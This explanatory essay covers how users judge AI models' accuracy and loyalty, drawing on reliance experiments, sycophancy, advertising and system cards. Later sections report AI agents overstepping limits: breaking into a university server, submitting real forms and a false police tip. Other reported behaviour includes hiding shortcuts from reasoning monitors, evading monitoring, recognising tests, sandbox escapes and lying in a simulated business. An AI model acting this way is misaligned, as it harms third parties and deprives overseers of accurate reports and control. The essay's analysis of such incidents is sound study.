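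Financial incentives changed this only a little. In the last three experiments, half the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. In one of these, with 843 people, a reminder of the payments appeared before every question. The payments raised the share of questions that people declined from 32% to 41% without the AI, and from 2% to 8% with it. People answered 27% of questions correctly without the AI and 16% with it. At these rates, the average participant stood to lose about 3 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 36 cents with it.

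The advice has this effect even when people don't seek it out. In the final experiment (853 people), it appeared on the screen automatically, as AI summaries do above search results. Without payments, people declined to answer 1% of the questions when they saw the advice and 35% when they didn't.

### When some of the advice is right

A study in which the advice is nearly always wrong can't show whether people can tell good advice from bad. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, mixed good and bad advice, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

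Their first experiment had 359 participants, of whom 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each time with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. The two figures would be equal if participants couldn't tell correct advice from wrong advice at all, and 100% and 0% if they always could.

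The 79.8% overstates how many people the chatbot misled, because its wrong answers were tempting ones and some participants would have written "10 cents" without help. The effect on accuracy is better evidence. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

The average of those last two figures is about 51%, so people did slightly better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with none. Their confidence rose from 65.3 to 77.0 out of 100, more than their accuracy did, and it wasn't significantly lower among those who had received more of the wrong answers. In a later experiment, 450 people rated their confidence after each puzzle and were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

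They could have caught many of these errors. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, which takes a few seconds to work out. Much of their failure to tell good advice from bad therefore came from not checking it. The film questions are different, because someone who has forgotten the colour of a uniform can't work it out by thinking.

### How to score reliance

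*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. The simplest way to score it counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and every rejection of correct advice as under-reliance. But this method also credits people with appropriate reliance when they had already worked out the correct answer before the chatbot agreed, even though they didn't rely on it.

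Ten of the 22 studies use a method that avoids this problem. Participants answer first, then see the advice, then answer again, and two scores cover the cases in which one side was right and the other wrong:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of questions on which a person switches to the correct answer, out of those that the person first got wrong and the AI got right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share on which a person keeps the correct answer, out of those that the person first got right and the AI got wrong.

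Suppose a user answers 100 questions and at first gets 60 right, while her assistant gets 80 right. They are both right on 50 and both wrong on 10. Only the assistant is right on 30, and only she is right on 10. The table shows how she would score with different habits, assuming that the questions they both got wrong stay wrong.

| What she does when they disagree | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final answers right |
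|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 0% | 100% | 60 |
| Always accepts the assistant's | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Switches on 24 of the 30, keeps her own on 4 of the 10 | 80% | 40% | 78 |
| Always picks whichever is right | 100% | 100% | 90 |

In the third row, she does much better than she would alone and may conclude that she uses the assistant well, but she would have got two more answers right by accepting all of its advice. The simple method would give her a score of about 93%, because she accepted 74 of 80 correct pieces of advice, but she had already reached the same answer on 50 of those.

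Shaw and Nave's percentages are of the simple kind, since their participants didn't answer before consulting the chatbot. The two-score method is less realistic, because hardly anyone chooses a hotel, for example, then asks an assistant for one and chooses again. Answering first also gives people something to compare the advice with, so these experiments may make users look more discerning than they are in everyday use. Of the 22 studies, 20 tested novices, who may judge advice worse than experts would.

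### Why experience can mislead

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people learn how good an assistant is by using it, under conditions that favored learning. Each of the 240 participants made 30 decisions about whether to rely on a simulated assistant, ten in each of three tasks, and saw the correct answer after every one. The assistant was set to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures.

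Participants carried their opinion of the assistant from one task into the next. For every 10 points higher they rated its accuracy at the end of one task, they expected its accuracy to be 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. At that rate, someone who finished the picture questions believing the assistant was right 90% of the time would begin travel planning with expectations 18 to 24 points higher than someone who finished the grammar task believing it was right 30% of the time.

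Biswas and colleagues treat this as a departure from rationality, because a rational user would judge the assistant afresh on each unrelated task. That seems too strict for real assistants. The same model does all the tasks, and a model that has done several well is probably more likely to do the next one well. But this inference can fail badly, because an assistant's abilities are uneven in ways that don't match people's. For example, an assistant may plan a complicated trip well and then copy a date incorrectly, a mistake that a person able to plan the trip would rarely make.

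Participants also changed their minds at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose a user believes an assistant is right 80% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen it get eight of ten answers right. A wrong answer should then lower her estimate to 8 out of 11, or about 73%. If she updates at half that rate, her estimate only falls to about 76%. Slow updating limits the harm from a run of bad luck, but it also means users take longer to notice when an assistant gets worse or better.

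Outside the laboratory, feedback is much worse. The family learns whether its hotel was noisy but not whether a quieter one was available for the same price. Users notice some errors, but fluent writing hides many others. One postgraduate interviewed for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) trusted ChatGPT for gathering information until he looked up its references and found that they didn't exist.

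In a survey of 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, frequent users trusted ChatGPT more than infrequent users did (3.43 against 2.85 on a five-point scale). Students who said they understood how language models work trusted it less than the others (3.06 against 3.35). Frequent users' higher trust may only mean that people who trust a tool use it more, and it would be a mistake to treat it as expert judgment.

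People overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks, according to *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes a study led by Aalto University in which people who used ChatGPT on reasoning problems also overestimated how well they themselves had done.

Users also judge an assistant by how it behaves, including how quickly it answers. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), people watched a person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. The same rules generated both sets of choices, but the 113 observers in the first experiment rated the robot's confidence at 54 out of 100 and the person's at 46. They rated either one as more confident when it answered faster. They also considered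 the robot more competent and more trustworthy.

How quickly an assistant answers is a poor clue to its accuracy. People hesitate when they are unsure, so speed is more informative when judging a person. An assistant may produce a wrong answer as quickly as a right one, and it may take longer because it is running a longer search.

The gap between robot and person seems to come from what people already believe machines are good at. The gap also appeared when the task was to say which of two countries has more people, but not when the task was to name the emotion on a face. In another experiment, 57 people watched one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54% of the time. The researchers then made both right 65% of the time, and people still rated the first as more confident, by 59 to 55. The difference is small, and these were labelled algorithms rather than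 chat assistants, but it suggests that users could go on judging an assistant by its old version after an update makes it better or worse.

### Current error rates and undertrust

The best models of late 2026 can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, yet chatbots still get everyday facts wrong. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) before the American midterm elections, found that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of those were merely incomplete or unclear. ISD judged that 12% could seriously mislead users and affect their ability to vote. In two answers, for example, the AI model Muse Spark put Election Day on November 4, a day late.

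Under the previous section's model of checking, looking up an election date on the official website is well worth the time, because the date is easy to check and a missed vote can't be undone. This is true even for a voter who has seen an assistant solve hard mathematics and might reasonably expect it to know the date.

About seven in ten answers had none of these faults, so the same results also count against dismissing chatbots. Whether a user should rely on a chatbot depends partly on what she would use instead. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by foreign states. The chatbots rejected the stories most of the time and did better than traditional search results. The AI summaries above search results also rejected them most of the time, but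 did worse than the traditional results. A user who distrusted chatbots and searched the web instead would have been more exposed to propaganda, as would one who assumed all AI answers were equally good and read only the summary.

Undertrust does more harm as assistants improve. If an assistant is right 98% of the time and a user rejects ten of its answers at random, she will reject 9.8 correct ones on average. Overruling the assistant makes sense only when her own answer is more likely to be right. She may well know better than the assistant whether her mother can manage a hotel's stairs, but she probably doesn't know better which of forty airlines is cheapest.

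Experiments that count only accepted and rejected advice leave out people who never ask for any. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected correct advice only 7.3% of the time when they had asked for it, which makes undertrust look rare. But on almost half the puzzles, they didn't consult the chatbot. That was sensible because the chatbot was wrong half the time, but it would have been a bad choice if the chatbot had nearly always been right. A poor first impression may also have lasting effects, since Raees and Papangelis list it among the things that make reliance less appropriate.

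### What improves users' judgement

The largest measured improvement comes from combining payment with feedback. In Shaw and Nave's experiment with 450 people, 238 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, 92.2% of the time compared with 87.6%. A warning that only made people more suspicious would have led them to follow correct advice less often. These participants got better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, though they still followed most of the wrong advice.

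The experiment can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues' results suggest that money alone has less effect than the two together. In their last two experiments, payments raised the share of correct answers among people with AI advice from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14%. Paid participants also asked for the advice less often when they had a choice. The comparison is rough, because effort helps more with solving a puzzle than with remembering a film. Still, most users already have a reason to care about the result, such as the price of a holiday, but they usually lack feedback.

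Raees and Papangelis found support for "cognitive forcing", designing an assistant so that people have to think before they accept its answer. *Thinking Twice* (2026) gives two examples, making users decide before they see the AI's advice and delaying the advice. It also cites earlier work in which people who decided first and then got help were more accurate than people working without AI. Raees and Papangelis summarize the direction of each intervention's effect but not its size, so their summary can't show whether a prompt to think would have as large an effect as payment and feedback did.

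Thinking first can also backfire. *Thinking Twice* describes how people who notice a conflict may either step back from their first answer or use the extra thought to justify it. Those who justify it will reject good advice with more conviction than before. Deciding first also removes much of the reason to delegate, since a family that has already chosen a hotel hardly needs an assistant to find one. An easier approach would be to list beforehand what the hotel must have and roughly what it should cost, and then compare the assistant's choice with the list.

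An assistant could instead state how sure it is. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found that people were more likely to accept recommendations given with high confidence, even wrong ones, and that low or inaccurate confidence led them to reject correct ones. Stated confidence is useful only if it is accurate, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. If only 60% of them are right, a user who believes the number will accept four wrong answers in every ten. Participants also found the system more useful when it expressed high confidence, which gives developers a commercial reason to make assistants sound sure. Even accurate figures may not be enough, since Raees and Papangelis list showing the AI's uncertainty among the measures with no effect on appropriate reliance.

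They report the same for two common kinds of explanation, those that point to similar examples and those that list the features behind a recommendation. Shaw and Nave's experiments make this less surprising, because the chatbot gave a short explanation for its wrong answers and most people accepted those answers.

Users can check an answer against the sources it links to, but a link alone doesn't show that the source supports the answer. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* cites a study commissioned by the *New York Times* in early 2026, in which 37% to 56% of the answers in Google's AI Overviews, depending on the model, cited sources that didn't support them. An unsupported answer may still be true, but users who take the link as proof have less reason to check it. For questions about voting, the most useful link is to the state's official election website. States United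 Democracy Center examined nearly 1,000 AI answers from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that the platforms directed voters there less than half the time.

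## Whether users can tell when an assistant is aligned with them

Users who get feedback can learn whether an assistant's answers are right, but they rarely learn whose interests its choices serve. Good past conduct is therefore weaker evidence of alignment than of competence. In most tasks, the user's interests don't conflict with the developer's. For example, an assistant that favours a hotel chain sponsoring its developer will make the same bookings as a loyal assistant in towns where the chain has no hotel. A long record of such bookings is little evidence of what the assistant will do in a town where the chain's hotel is mediocre.

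### Twenty bookings without a suspicion

Suppose a user has one of two assistants and doesn't know which. The loyal one always acts in her interest. The other steers 5% of bookings to a sponsor and otherwise behaves identically. She initially considers the two equally likely, and after 20 bookings she has noticed no steering.

What she has learned depends on the share of steered bookings she would have noticed. Call it *d*. The steering assistant gets through one booking without arousing suspicion with probability 1 − 0.05*d*, and through 20 with that number multiplied by itself 20 times. The loyal assistant always gets through, assuming she never suspects it wrongly. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she has the loyal one is then

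1 / (1 + (1 − 0.05*d*)²⁰).

If she would notice every steered booking, a steering assistant would have had only a 36% chance of going unnoticed, and the chance that hers is loyal rises to 74%. If she would notice one in five, a steering assistant would have had an 82% chance of going unnoticed, so the chance that hers is loyal rises to only 55%.

| Steered bookings she would notice | Chance of the loyal assistant after 20 clean bookings | Clean bookings needed to reach 95% |
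|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 58 |
| One in five | 55% | 293 |
| None | 50% | No number is enough |

At four trips a year, 58 bookings would take more than 14 years and 293 would take 73. The careful user, who has booked four trips, would have raised her confidence from 50% to only 55%, even if she would have noticed every steered booking.

The arithmetic would be the same for an assistant that got 5% of its dates wrong. But users notice wrong dates much more easily than steering, so the top row of the table often applies when a user judges competence, while a row near the bottom probably applies when she judges alignment. In the bottom row, her bookings don't change her estimate. If she began 90% sure that the assistant was loyal, she ends 90% sure, and any good reason for that confidence has to come from something other than her bookings.

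Knowing who the sponsor is would help the user only a little. Suppose a loyal assistant would choose the sponsor's hotels on merit for 10% of trips, and a steering assistant would choose them for 15%. The user finds the sponsor's hotels in three of her 20 bookings, which is the steering assistant's average. If she started out thinking there was a 50% chance that her assistant was the steering one, this result would raise it only to about 56%.

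### Warmth and agreement

With so little to learn from the record, users judge an assistant by how it comes across. Human-like warmth is a poor cue, since an assistant that sells its rankings can sound as warm as a loyal one, and it may even count slightly against an assistant. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, compared five language models with versions retrained to sound warmer. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and were more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. A developer could train for warmth and accuracy together, so a friendly assistant isn't necessarily a bad one, but the man who liked his assistant's voice was relying on a cue that can go with worse advice.

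Agreement is hard to resist because an assistant that agrees with you seems to understand what you want. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed almost anything they proposed. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had looked good in routine tests and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' reaction and later said that this was the wrong call.

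Users who judge an assistant by whether it agrees with them can end up trusting one that serves them less well. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives, people who got flattering answers became more certain that they were right and less willing to make up. They also trusted the flattering model more and wanted to use it again.

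*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) varied an assistant's tone and agreement separately. When the assistant complimented users and also changed its position to agree with them, they found it less authentic and trusted it less. When it changed its position but kept a neutral tone, they trusted it more. Users seem to notice gushing but miss agreement that a neutral tone makes look like honest judgement. A developer who knew this could cut the compliments and keep the agreement.

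### Advice in the user's own terms

A more discerning user might look at the assistant's reasons as well as its conclusions. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a work presentation.

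For someone who values kindness above achievement, going to the party is the choice that matches their questionnaire answers. One adviser recommended going because it shows care for the friend, so both its decision and its reason matched. Another recommended going because it would strengthen the participant's reputation, so only its decision matched. The last recommended staying at home, on the grounds that caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself, so only its reason matched.

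Participants most often wanted to ask the adviser that shared only their reasons (40%), followed by the one that matched both their reasons and their decision (31%) and the one that shared only their decision (29%). Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an alternative that still starts from what they care about. That is plausible, but nobody asked the participants what they would have done, so the "matching" decision was an inference from the questionnaire. A kind person may well have been hoping for permission to stay at home.

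The preference faded when participants considered giving the advisers work. Choices shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the adviser that shared only their reasons towards the one that also shared their decision, although no adviser was a clear favourite for these tasks. Participants rejected all three in 12% of choices when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message, and 38% when it would act for them. The tasks were hypothetical and participants couldn't see how the advisers would handle them, so these figures measure willingness to rely on the advisers, not actual reliance. The caution was still sensible, because people can ignore advice but have to live with decisions they delegate.

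How the researchers built the replies matters more for alignment than which adviser won. For every dilemma, a language model was able to write four replies, arguing for each option from each of the two competing values. An assistant that knows a family cares about peace and quiet can therefore recommend the sponsor's hotel because it is "set back from the road", even though the better hotel would have had some quiet feature too. A sponsor would want to imitate the adviser that people most wanted to ask, since that adviser argues from the user's values for a different choice.

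### Sponsored answers

Advertising gives a developer an ongoing reason to do that. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answers, and not let them influence what ChatGPT recommends. At about the same time, Anthropic announced that its assistant Claude would carry no advertising.

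Users can see a labelled advertisement below an answer and allow for the conflict of interest. If the company promises that advertising does not influence the answer itself, users will struggle to tell whether it has kept that promise, because the answer would look much the same either way.

Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) raised this concern in *AI loyalty*, when assistants could do only simple tasks such as playing music and setting timers. They noted that an assistant might encourage purchases from a particular seller without disclosing it, and that people who use a free service usually give up something less obvious than money in return. They doubted that disclosure would be enough. If the law let companies bury the notice in the terms of service, users wouldn't read it, and if the law required a notice with every answer, users would dismiss it as they do cookie banners. They therefore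 wanted developers to remove clear conflicts of interest and give users prominent notice of any that remained.

In an experiment by Tang, Sun and colleagues, *GenAI Advertising* (2024), 179 people used a chatbot whose answers contained no advertisements, unlabelled product advertisements, or labelled ones. Participants struggled to detect the advertisements, and they rated the answers with unlabelled advertisements more highly. Once they knew about the advertisements, they found the practice manipulative and intrusive. Labels change what people think of the assistant, which is a reason to require them but also gives developers a reason to omit them.

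People notice some steering, particularly if it is clumsy. In a small 2024 test of whether its own models could sabotage human decisions, Anthropic had a model push people towards the wrong choice. Many people noticed, or found out when they checked the model's work, while others seemed to accept its advice without question. A pushier version made people more suspicious. In the booking example, this means *d* is above zero, and a developer can lower it by steering gently.

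In a real case that involved no sponsor, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 deliberately weakened its answers to some requests without telling users, Fortune (2026) reported in June. This was meant to prevent misuse. For other restricted subjects, the assistant openly passed users to a less powerful model. Anthropic estimated that the hidden restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If the affected requests had been spread evenly, a user who sent 1,000 requests would have had a 26% chance of getting at least one weakened answer, and would probably have taken it for an ordinary poor answer. The restriction became known because Anthropic had described it in the model's system card.

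### Developers misjudge alignment too

A developer can read the full record of what its model did, which users of most assistants never see, and can run the same task thousands of times. Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 show that a developer can still get a lot wrong.

In July, Anthropic reported that three of its models had attacked real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. The earliest incidents dated from April. The company began reviewing its transcripts on July 23 and stopped all such tests the same day.

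Anthropic's July report described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had believed its targets were part of the simulation. The company revised this view in September, as noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes. Its later assessment identified two alignment problems. The first was biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and the second was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Even the people who trained the model, who had access to every transcript, needed a second look to decide whether Claude had made an honest mistake or had a bad disposition.

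On October 9 Anthropic reported more unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes the cases. A model using a university's public analysis tool got an error message, found a security flaw in the site, and used it to run commands on the university's server and finish its calculation. Another was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy became unavailable, it went to the real site and submitted the real form. Testers had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the last step of a form, but it submitted the form several times, apparently because it expected one more confirmation page.

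In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. It submitted a tip claiming to recall someone "matching the description in the area", although the page described no suspect. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks Claude was making up sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam. Claude sent the tip on July 18, Anthropic discovered it on September 28, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

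Anthropic judged the real-world effects of the October cases minimal, and nothing in them suggests that Claude was secretly working for someone else. In most of them, Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped, which Anthropic calls persistence, and many began with an unclear or impossible task. This misalignment differs from paid rankings, because an assistant that breaks into a server to finish a user's calculation is, if anything, trying too hard to help that user. But a user who sees only the finished calculation can't tell how the assistant got it, and may have to explain the break-in to the university.

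Users also can't tell whether an assistant is aligned with them from its own account of its motives. Anthropic stressed that nobody can reliably establish a model's motives from its explanations alone, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026). A family that asks its assistant whether it favours any hotels is relying on such an explanation.

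These incidents were rare. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four incidents of the kind it had first reported in July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That rate, about one in 120 million, doesn't measure how often Claude misbehaves when it has the opportunity, because most of those transcripts presumably offered none. Behaviour can be extremely rare overall but fairly common in the few situations that bring it out. All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner, and in one of them Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The model that submitted the real government form also did so several times in the same test, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*.

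ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが"軽微な違反"をやりたい放題* (2026) explains that Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, partly to make rare behaviour easier to find. A low count after that much searching is mildly reassuring, but it covers only one company's models and only behaviour that the company's searches could detect. Mint cites an expert who suspects that leading developers have had other incidents that they haven't detected or haven't disclosed.

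### Penalising what a model admits

Developers often learn about misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google had accidentally interfered with this source of information. While the company was training a model to stop taking shortcuts, which are ways of getting credit for a task without properly doing it, it also applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning.

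The number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%. The fall in open discussion therefore didn't show that the model was taking fewer shortcuts, although anyone tracking only that number would have thought the training was working. Similarly, a parent who fines a teenager for admitting to speeding will hear fewer admissions even if the teenager drives just as fast.

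This happened by accident in one training run, and Google caught it. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why the company doesn't normally penalise what its models write in their reasoning. *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the model's published safety reports, quotes Google saying that it also avoids training directly against the systems that monitor this reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks this restraint has kept the reasoning useful so far. He also notes that Argon can often defeat this kind of monitoring when it has a motive to, although its performance on hard tasks then suffers. It also recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models did. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, which would make a developer's thousand clean runs weaker evidence, much as the user's 20 clean bookings were.

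Training on users' approval could go wrong in the same way. If users complain whenever an assistant mentions that a hotel is a sponsor, and the developer trains the assistant to avoid complaints, the assistant may learn to stop mentioning sponsors, even if nobody intended that.

### How quickly the public finds out

This may be too pessimistic. A single user has only 20 bookings to judge from, but a popular assistant has millions of users, as well as rivals, journalists and researchers who would like to expose any steering. If an assistant steered 5% of a million bookings and users noticed only one in 10,000 of the steered ones, five people would still notice, and one of them might post about it.

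Commercial incentives can also favour the user. Aguirre and colleagues argue that loyalty would be a selling point because people share more with an assistant they trust, which lets it serve them better, so they keep using it. A developer caught betraying its users would lose this advantage, which would be a large loss for a company with a billion customers.

Some recent cases fit this argument. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update within three days. Anthropic apologised for Fable 5's hidden restriction a day after Fortune's report, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. The company said that invisible safeguards had let it release the model sooner, but that this was the wrong tradeoff.

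Within a day of the release of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the AI safety start-up Andon Labs reported on how the model had run a simulated vending-machine business, according to iXBT's *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026). Argon ranked third by final account balance, partly because it forged confirmation letters, lied to suppliers and refused refunds for faulty goods. In one published log, it reasoned that it should ignore a customer's refund request because paying would lower its score.

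But each of these cases left evidence. Anyone reading calmly could see the flattery in the replies, Anthropic had described the hidden restriction in writing, and Andon Labs had the logs. An assistant that steers users to a slightly worse hotel leaves no such evidence, and five people who suspect steering would be hard to pick out from the thousands who complain about hotels for ordinary reasons. Counting the exposed cases also doesn't reveal how many go unexposed.

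Pooling many users' bookings is a better way to detect an assistant's bias toward a sponsor than waiting for complaints. If a sponsor's hotels deserve 10% of bookings but get 15%, one user's 20 bookings would hardly reveal the difference. Across 2,000 bookings, the sponsor would get about 300 instead of about 200, a difference far too large to be chance. Someone would need access to the bookings and a fair idea of the right share, perhaps from running the same requests through several assistants.

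Secretly selling places in an assistant's rankings also requires buyers. Every hotel that receives the offer knows about it, including those that refuse and then lose bookings, and so do the employees who send the invoices. A scheme large enough to make much money would have hundreds of possible witnesses, so a user may learn of it from a newspaper long before she could have worked it out from her own trips.

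A bias that arises by accident in training has no such witnesses. If an assistant slightly prefers large hotel chains because people wrote more about them, no hotel has paid for that preference, and perhaps nobody at the developer knows about it. Nobody will correct it until someone thinks to look for it.

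## What a developer's documentation can and cannot establish

If a developer publishes what it learns from its own tests and records, a family could find out things about its assistant that it would never learn from twenty bookings. The main document of this kind is the system card, which describes a model's abilities, the developer's tests of the model, and the risks the developer expects. Developers now routinely publish system cards. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists cards, or additions to cards, for an image generator, a cybersecurity model and updates to models already in use.

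### Inside a system card

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model. Fable, the version for general use, has stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. The card for the pair begins with the model's training. Judging by the sections that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, it then covers the tests that Anthropic's own safety policy requires, including those for biological threats; a report on the model's capabilities by the outside testing organisation METR; the risk from misalignment; cybersecurity; and safeguards against harmful requests. Another section covers the model's safety as an agent, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the assistant reads, such as a hotel's web page.

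Some of the results are precise. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of all scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The drop from 39% is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is about four scenarios in 1,800, too small to be a reason to prefer either model.

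Other parts leave more to the reader's judgement. Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, but gives no number to compare with other risks. Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many of these cards, used the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here" for his discussion of one kind of risk from autonomous AI.

These sections deal mainly with severe harm, and only some of what they cover matters to a family booking a holiday. Resistance to prompt injection matters because a dishonest hotel could use hidden instructions to redirect a booking. But whether hotels pay for their place in the rankings depends on the product and the contracts behind it. A travel company that builds its assistant on Claude could start taking hotels' money for higher rankings without making anything in Anthropic's card untrue.

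Cards also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of September 1 described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the company's most capable model, and Anthropic released their successors about ten weeks later. OpenAI revised some of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra after publishing the card, and added the new results in an appendix on September 22. A week later it added another appendix about dots, the always-on agents that run on the model. Readers therefore need to know which model a card covers and when the developer last changed it.

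### Whether documents can replace trust

Manzini and colleagues say that documentation can in certain cases "largely replace" direct trust in developers. They also say, citing a 2023 review of trust in autonomous systems by Smith, Manzini and two others, that documentation is only a signal of trustworthiness. These claims are in tension, particularly because Manzini and colleagues think evidence could demonstrate an assistant's alignment, among other things, but also say that no document can demonstrate alignment completely.

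The two statements are compatible if "largely replace" applies to narrow claims that readers or experts can check, and "signal" applies to trustworthiness as a whole. If a developer claims that its assistant compares at least 200 hotels for every request, and the assistant gives the user the full list each time, she can count the hotels and doesn't have to trust anyone about the number. But a claim that the assistant always acts in her interest covers situations that haven't happened yet, so even the best document can only make it more probable. Manzini and colleagues were therefore wrong to choose alignment as their example of replacement, since it is one of the hardest things to demonstrate.

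Even a good document usually changes what readers have to trust the developer about, without removing the need for trust. Someone who believes a model card because of its test results is trusting the developer to have run the tests as described and to have reported the bad results too. This can still be progress. A precise false figure is riskier for the company than a vague boast, because an employee who knows the real figure can expose the false one.

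### When publishing something is evidence

How much a signal is worth as evidence depends on who else could have sent it. The economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) shows this for education. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, but employers can't tell them apart. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones ½. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units and 1 to everyone else. If *y* is more than 1, the less productive workers won't get the education, because it would cost them more than the extra pay. The more productive ones will get it as long as *y*/2 is less than 1, so any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups, even if the education teaches them nothing.

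*Trust in Signs* (2001), by Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta, applies similar reasoning to trust. People can't observe honesty and competence directly, so they look for visible signs of them, which anyone who wants to exploit trust has a reason to imitate. Deciding whether to trust a person then becomes a matter of deciding whether to trust the signs. A sign is most useful when a trustworthy person can easily produce it and an impostor can't.

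An act distinguishes sound developers from unsound ones only if it is worthwhile for sound developers but not for unsound ones. Suppose users' trust is worth 10 units of effort to either kind of developer. Writing its own model card takes either kind 1 unit. Letting outsiders test the model takes a sound developer 4 units, mostly in staff time, but takes an unsound one 15, because it would have to fix or hide many problems first.

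| Act | Net gain to a sound developer | Net gain to an unsound developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a self-written card | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Accepting outside tests | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 15 = −5 |

Both developers publish a card, so a reader can't tell which one is sound from the existence of a card. Only the sound developer accepts outside tests, so a reader who knew these costs could identify it by that choice alone.

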